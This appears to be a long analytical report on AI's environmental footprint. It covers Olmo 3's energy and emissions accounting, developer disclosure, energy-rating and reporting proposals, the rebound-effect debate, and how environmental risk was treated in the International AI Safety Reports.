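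The figure in the data-generation row is less certain than the two above it. The laboratory produced this data on Frontier, a government supercomputer in Tennessee with AMD chips. The 675 tonnes match a calculation that uses an assumed 200 watts per processor and the Texas data centre's overhead and carbon intensity, so they don't reflect Frontier's own power supply.

### Why development took most of the computing

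Excluding data generation, development accounted for 82.2% of GPU-hours, or 4.6 hours of experiments, tuning and failed runs for every hour of final training. This is far below LISA's ratio of about 2,000, but a report on the final runs alone would still be very misleading.

Development's share of GPU-hours doubled from 41% in Morrison and colleagues' earlier study to 82.2%. They give the earlier figure as "~50%" of total compute, but that 50% was development relative to final training. They attribute the increase to the growing number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. This can explain only part of the increase, since development took 68.5% even within pretraining, the first and largest stage. Pretraining and the next stage, for which the team tested many mixtures of data, account for about three quarters of all development hours.

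Olmo 3 comes from one mid-sized developer that shares its models and methods openly, and a commercial company might divide its computing differently. Denain and Wu (2026) provide the best outside check in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The remaining 77% to 90% went to experiments, data generation, unreleased models and other work.

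The agreement with Olmo 3 is encouraging but rough. Only OpenAI fits Morrison and colleagues' description of these companies as "frontier-scale". It had $5 billion of such spending, compared with $216 million at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax. Denain and Wu also measured spending rather than energy. They point out that experiments usually use chips less fully than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation.

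### The reasoning model

Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took 98,464 kWh, 17 times the 5,659 kWh for Instruct. Nearly all the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems, and is trained to favor the kinds of attempts that succeed. One group of GPUs generates the attempts while another updates the model.

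Think's attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens, with a maximum of 32,768, which the model has to write one at a time. Think also trained for more steps. The GPUs that adjusted the model processed a total of 18.7 billion tokens for Think and 564 million for Instruct. Generating the attempts used 87% of the energy for Think's post-training, and the GPUs that adjusted the model were idle about three quarters of the time while more text was being generated. This stage raised scores on tests of complex reasoning by 5 to 6 points and on tests of instruction-following by 8 to 13.

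The factor of 17 applies only to post-training. The base model that both versions share took 1,514,671 kWh. With the base model included, the totals are 1,613,135 kWh for Think and 1,520,330 kWh for Instruct, a difference of about 6%. The base model's training included a stage on worked reasoning, which also improved Instruct. Counting that stage toward Think alone would raise the difference to 8%.

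But 6% understates what reasoning cost the project, because it covers final runs only. With experiments included but data generation left out, reinforcement learning took 17% of GPU-hours, and the paper does not divide those experiments between Think and Instruct. The 6% is also a one-time cost, whereas long answers take more energy every time someone uses the model. On Oviedo's estimates, about 26 million long answers would use as much extra energy as Think's post-training did. (Those estimates are mostly for larger models, so Olmo 3 would probably need more answers than that.)

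### Water and hardware

The water figures in the table's first three rows include only estimated consumption by power plants. The Texas data centre cools its machines with water in a closed loop, so the researchers counted none for cooling. Morrison and colleagues conclude that water use depends mainly on cooling systems and power plants, and that public debate wrongly blames the AI workload. The same job can use very different amounts of water in different places. But they also acknowledge that water use at any one site rises with energy use. A developer who runs fewer experiments will therefore save water too.

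The manufacturing row is the roughest because Nvidia doesn't publish emissions for making its GPUs. The researchers instead reused an estimate of 463 kg per GPU from Luccioni's study of BLOOM, an older language model. Spread over an assumed four-year life, that comes to 13 grams per GPU-hour. Judging by the 172-tonne figure, they also applied this rate to Frontier's AMD processors, counting each chip as two GPUs.

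Manufacturing makes up 4% of Olmo 3's total, while in Google's figures non-electricity emissions are about 30% of a prompt's footprint. Much of that gap exists because Google's figures include a credit for clean power, which reduces the emissions counted for electricity. If electricity were counted at the grid's carbon intensity, Google's non-electricity share would be about 11%.

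## Policy proposals and the International AI Safety Report

The 2019 paper recommended reporting training costs, providing public computing for academics and focusing more on efficiency. All three have partly happened, but it is hard to show that the paper caused any of them.

In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics time on government supercomputers and on machines that companies donate. Strubell's group had instead imagined a centre that bought its own GPUs. The idea of public computing also had better-connected backers. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI lobbied for a "national research cloud" in 2020, and Congress ordered a study soon afterwards.

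In the early 2020s, the main NLP conferences adopted a checklist that they use to ask authors for their model's size, total computing budget and hardware. This is close to the first of the 2019 recommendations, but Jesse Dodge, who later coauthored the cloud study with Strubell, had proposed something similar in a separate paper that year. The conferences still don't require efficiency, so a paper can be accepted on accuracy alone.

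Energy reporting has gone furthest in Europe. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to record each model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers that have not measured it may estimate it from the computing used. The figure goes into technical documents that regulators can request but the public may never see. Many open models are exempt. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which Strubell helped write, says the Act's mandate focuses on training, although data processing and everyday use need reporting too.

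The 2019 estimate has a documented but indirect link to this law. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, write that the index's first edition informed the Act's transparency requirements. They list the 2021 paper by Patterson's team, which was largely a reply to Strubell, among the research behind the index's questions on computing, but they do not list the 2019 paper itself. This does not show that the energy clause in particular came from the index.

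### How much developers disclose

The index scores 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Three questions cover the energy, emissions and water use of the final training run. Another asks for the total computing used, including experiments, but none asks for the energy used by experiments or everyday use. A developer like Olmo 3's could therefore get full marks on energy without reporting the energy used in most of its GPU-hours.

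The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The fall is partly an effect of new questions and newly included companies. AI21 Labs is a cleaner case. In 2024 it reported using 570,000 to 760,000 kWh and emitting 2 to 300 tonnes of CO2e, and in 2025 it disclosed neither. (An emissions range that wide was not much of a disclosure to begin with.)

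### Energy ratings and reporting standards

In 2024 Strubell, Luccioni and others published a *Nature* article titled "Light bulbs have energy ratings — so why can't AI chatbots?" In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) write that labels such as Energy Star have encouraged companies to make and sell more efficient household appliances, but that the obstacle for AI is that no national or international body has the authority to run such a scheme.

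The Financial Times' *We still don't know how much energy AI consumes* describes a voluntary attempt at an energy rating, the AI Energy Score, by Salesforce, Hugging Face, the AI developer Cohere and Carnegie Mellon. Its main difficulty is that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run only on machines that outsiders can't inspect, whereas anyone can buy a refrigerator and test it. A rating would also have to set a standard answer length and number of queries per batch, since both greatly affect the result.

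In *A Holistic Framework for Measuring and Reporting AI’s Impacts*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kneese and Strubell (2025) also called for clear standards for estimating the energy needs of whole data centres and reporting the centres' effects. Carnegie Mellon University's *Building Public Trust* adds that the framework would give affected communities a say and use the data in government decisions.

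Others have made similar proposals. Carnegie Mellon University's *Measuring AI's Energy and Environmental Footprint* proposes a six-month voluntary program under two federal agencies, followed by a gradual move to mandatory reporting. *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to have the Energy Information Administration set a standard measurement method covering everything from servers to lighting.

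That would help people who plan the electricity grid, but the group's list of items does not separate AI from other computing. Strubell said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Using AI in Energy Applications at CMU* that academics are held back by a lack of data on "what the workloads actually are in data centers". A company could report every kilowatt-hour under the proposed standard without disclosing which workloads used the electricity.

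### "Small, but they are also huge"

Strubell wrote *AI’s Energy Impact Is Still Small*, an essay for the magazine MIT Technology Review, with Costa Samaras, who directs Carnegie Mellon's Scott Institute for Energy Innovation, and Ramayya Krishnan, one of the university's deans. They described the energy and climate impacts of data centres as "small, but they are also huge" (Samaras, Strubell and Krishnan, 2025).

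The US generated about 4,300 billion kWh of electricity in 2024, and the authors expect that it may need another 1,000 to 1,200 billion a year within a decade. Electric vehicles account for almost half of the increase, electrified buildings and industry for another 30%, and AI and data centres for only 22%. The demand from data centres still matters greatly because it comes first. They already use a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and the authors argue that a country that can't supply them cleanly won't be able to do so for electric cars and buildings either.

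Whether this is "small" depends on the forecast, however. The 22% comes to between 220 and 264 billion kWh over the decade. The essay also quotes a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that data centres could use 6% to 12% of US electricity by 2028, compared with 4.4% now. At 6% of today's supply, they would add about 70 billion kWh in a few years, but at 12% they would add about 330 billion, more than the essay's figure for the whole decade.

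The essay's claim of urgency has held up better. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026), the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid issued its highest level of alert in May 2026, citing concerns about both the size of data centres' demand and the type of load.

The essay proposes a "Grid New Deal" of public and private investment. Data centres that bring their own clean power could connect to the grid sooner, infrastructure banks could pay for transmission lines, and operators would publish their energy use. It also suggests a "climate amendment" to the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, under which AI's growth should add more clean power than it uses and not raise people's bills.

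These proposals all assume that AI will keep growing and aim to make that growth clean. In a paper from the same year, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford are much more sceptical. They regret that ideas such as a carbon tax on data centres, or limits on the scale of AI, "remain on the fringes of the field", and doubt that companies will cut their impact while they profit from growth. Strubell signed both the essay and the paper, but their remark to Carnegie Mellon that "you can have both innovation and sustainability" is closer to the essay.

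### The rebound argument

The sceptical paper rests on the rebound effect, which Strubell had already held against Google's forecast of a plateau. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a service answers 1,000 queries at 0.4 Wh each, using 400 Wh, and its engineers then halve the energy per query. The total depends on how many queries people make afterwards:

| Queries afterwards | Total energy (Wh) | Share of the expected saving lost |
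|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | None |
| 1,500 | 300 | Half |
| 2,000 | 400 | All |
| 3,000 | 600 | All, and 200 Wh more |

Total energy falls only if the number of queries less than doubles. The second row shows an ordinary rebound, and the last shows Jevons' paradox. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: a gain in efficiency and elastic demand. Demand is elastic when use grows by a larger percentage than the price falls. Strictly, only the paradox requires this, since any increase in use in response to a lower price produces some rebound.

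Electricity is also only part of the cost of a query. If it made up a tenth, halving it would lower the cost by 5%, and a 5% discount is unlikely to double use. The rebound argument is stronger for methods such as batching, which also reduce hardware costs by letting one chip serve more people. Many people use chatbots for free, so their rebound would have to come from the company, which might spend its savings on longer answers or on adding AI to more products.

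Luccioni and colleagues also count less direct effects. New AI features can push people to replace their phones, as Apple's did by running only on recent iPhones, and better-targeted advertising can sell more goods. Some of these effects benefit the environment. For example, technology companies' long-term contracts for renewable power have helped finance wind and solar plants that other customers also use.

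As evidence of a direct rebound, they note that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although its chips had become more efficient. As with the training data that Morand and colleagues analysed, this does not prove that one caused the other. The paper acknowledges that forecasts of runaway energy use during the dot-com boom were wrong, partly because they missed gains in data-centre efficiency, and that Jevons' paradox explains less when a technology spreads through a whole economy. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a later study that cites the paper, states without these caveats that companies "systematically" reinvest efficiency gains in expansion, with a net negative effect.

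Strubell had been less careful in Marketplace's *Greater, newer AI models come with environmental impacts* (2024), an interview in which they said that use would grow in proportion to efficiency. Taken literally, this is the third row of the table, where total energy stays the same. They also said that a chat response took about 16% of a phone charge. On the figure for phone charging that their study first used, this is nearly 2 Wh, or about 40 times the study's own average for generating text. (The transcript was edited, so the slip may not be theirs.)

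Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed the prospect of a rebound. He greeted a cheap new Chinese model with "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that AI use would "skyrocket" (quoted in Diab, 2025). In *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative*, Diab, a law professor, draws on Luccioni and colleagues to argue that disclosure must be compulsory because voluntary reports miss so much of the impact. He also notes that Luccioni and colleagues say little about what their larger reforms would involve.

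Energy ratings reward lower energy use per query, but a rebound can offset that saving. A tax on energy or carbon works better against a rebound because it keeps the price from falling as far, and Luccioni and colleagues cite research suggesting that such policies help.

### The case that growth is manageable

Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, takes an optimistic view of AI's energy use in an essay for Carnegie Mellon University. He writes that chips and algorithms are improving exponentially, which can offset much of the growth in power use, though he admits that demand is still rising rapidly. The industrial revolution and modern transport also required more energy, and he expects AI's benefits to justify its energy use as theirs did.

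*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, accepts that data centres put physical stress on the grid. But it argues that critics propose bans or caps where technical fixes would be enough, and that they blame data centres for higher household bills that have other causes. This side can also point to the International Energy Agency's projection in late 2024 that data centres would account for less than a tenth of the growth in the world's electricity demand up to 2030.

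The two sides disagree about numbers that companies have but don't publish. To tell whether efficiency gains outweigh growth in use, researchers would need each large company's yearly number of queries and mean energy per query, with training energy listed separately. If the median were close to the mean, Google's 33-fold cut in energy for the median prompt would outweigh any growth in prompts of less than 33-fold. The best evidence of a rebound would be records of how use changed when a company cut the price of one model and kept the price of another the same.

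Whether clean power can keep up is just as hard to check. Bengio's report puts the electricity of US data centres at 548 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, almost 50% above the national average. The Regulatory Review's *Why Responsible AI Growth Depends on Industry Transparency* (2026) gives totals of 176 billion kWh and 61 million tonnes for 2023, which works out at 347 grams per kWh. The two sources therefore disagree on whether data centres run on dirtier power than the national average.

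### The first International AI Safety Report

Strubell was one of 28 people in the writing group of the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. At the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, world leaders had agreed to support the report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers. The report summarizes evidence and does not recommend policies.

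Strubell is an obvious candidate to have worked on the report's "Risks to the environment" section, but the report does not list authors by section and, according to a disclaimer, does not represent the views of any individual in the writing group.

The International AI Safety Report calls general-purpose AI a "moderate but rapidly growing" contributor to environmental harm. Data centres and data networks cause about 1% of the world's energy-related emissions, and AI uses 10% to 28% of data centres' energy. Multiplying the two gives AI a share of 0.1% to 0.28% of energy-related emissions, or 0.06% to 0.17% of all greenhouse gas emissions.

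This is a rough calculation. It applies AI's share of data centres to the networks as well, which by the report's figures use about as much electricity. If AI accounts for little of the network traffic, the estimate could be too high by a factor of nearly two. On the other hand, the emissions total dates from 2020, before the boom in generative AI.

According to the section, there is strong evidence that everyday use of AI models takes more energy than training them. It cites 2022 reports from Google and Meta that everyday use accounted for 60% to 70% of the energy their AI workloads consumed. Those figures are from before chatbots became popular, and they cover all of the two companies' machine learning.

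Efficiency is improving too slowly to offset the growth in computing used for training. The energy needed for each unit of computation falls by about 26% a year, while the computing used for training grows about fourfold, so the energy used for training grows about threefold a year (4 × 0.74). To hold it level, the energy per unit would have to fall by 75% every year. The International AI Safety Report also considers cleaner power, carbon offsets and pausing jobs when demand peaks, and finds "no silver bullet" among them.

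The report states that economists have found that efficiency gains tend to increase total energy use. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford are more cautious about the rebound effect and treat this claim as true only under certain conditions.

The account of what nobody can measure is probably the most useful part for policymakers. Existing rules do not require developers to report training separately from use, or general-purpose models separately from narrower ones. Developers also do not have to say whether customers use AI to cut emissions or to find oil. Without this breakdown, governments can't set sensible energy targets for particular models or tasks.

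### Environmental harm as a systemic risk

The report sorts risks into malicious use, such as cyberattacks; malfunctions, which include loss of control; and systemic risks. The last group includes environmental risks, along with unemployment, market concentration, and risks to privacy and copyright. These harms can arise even when a model works as intended and nobody misuses it, because so many people and companies use it at once. Testing a model before release, one of the main defences against the other kinds of risk, would do little to reduce its electricity use.

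The International AI Safety Report lists environmental risks alongside other risks from AI, but that does not make them equally grave. The report, which also discusses biological weapons, describes AI's environmental impact only as "moderate". Still, the listing presented the subject to governments in a document about AI safety, a field where researchers had paid little attention to it.

The second report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's capabilities. A footnote lists environmental impacts, along with bias, privacy and copyright, among the subjects that the 2025 report covered and this one omits. The only systemic risks with their own sections are those to jobs and to human autonomy. The report still mentions energy, but as a possible bottleneck for AI progress. Strubell is not among the named contributors.

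The stated reason for the change is that the new report is meant to complement assessments of AI's broader effects, such as the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The reason given is not that the harm is small. The change also brings the series closer to the Bletchley summit's declaration, which singled out risks at the frontier of AI.

Strubell does not appear to have taken a public position on loss of control or most other risks in the 2025 report, and because of the disclaimer, their membership of the writing group can't be taken as one. Their comments on AI's dangers mostly concern the environment and unequal access to computing. When discussing the climate in the Marketplace interview, they called AI a tool with "dual use". They said they were excited about using it to find materials for batteries and solar cells, but warned that other applications might do more harm than good.
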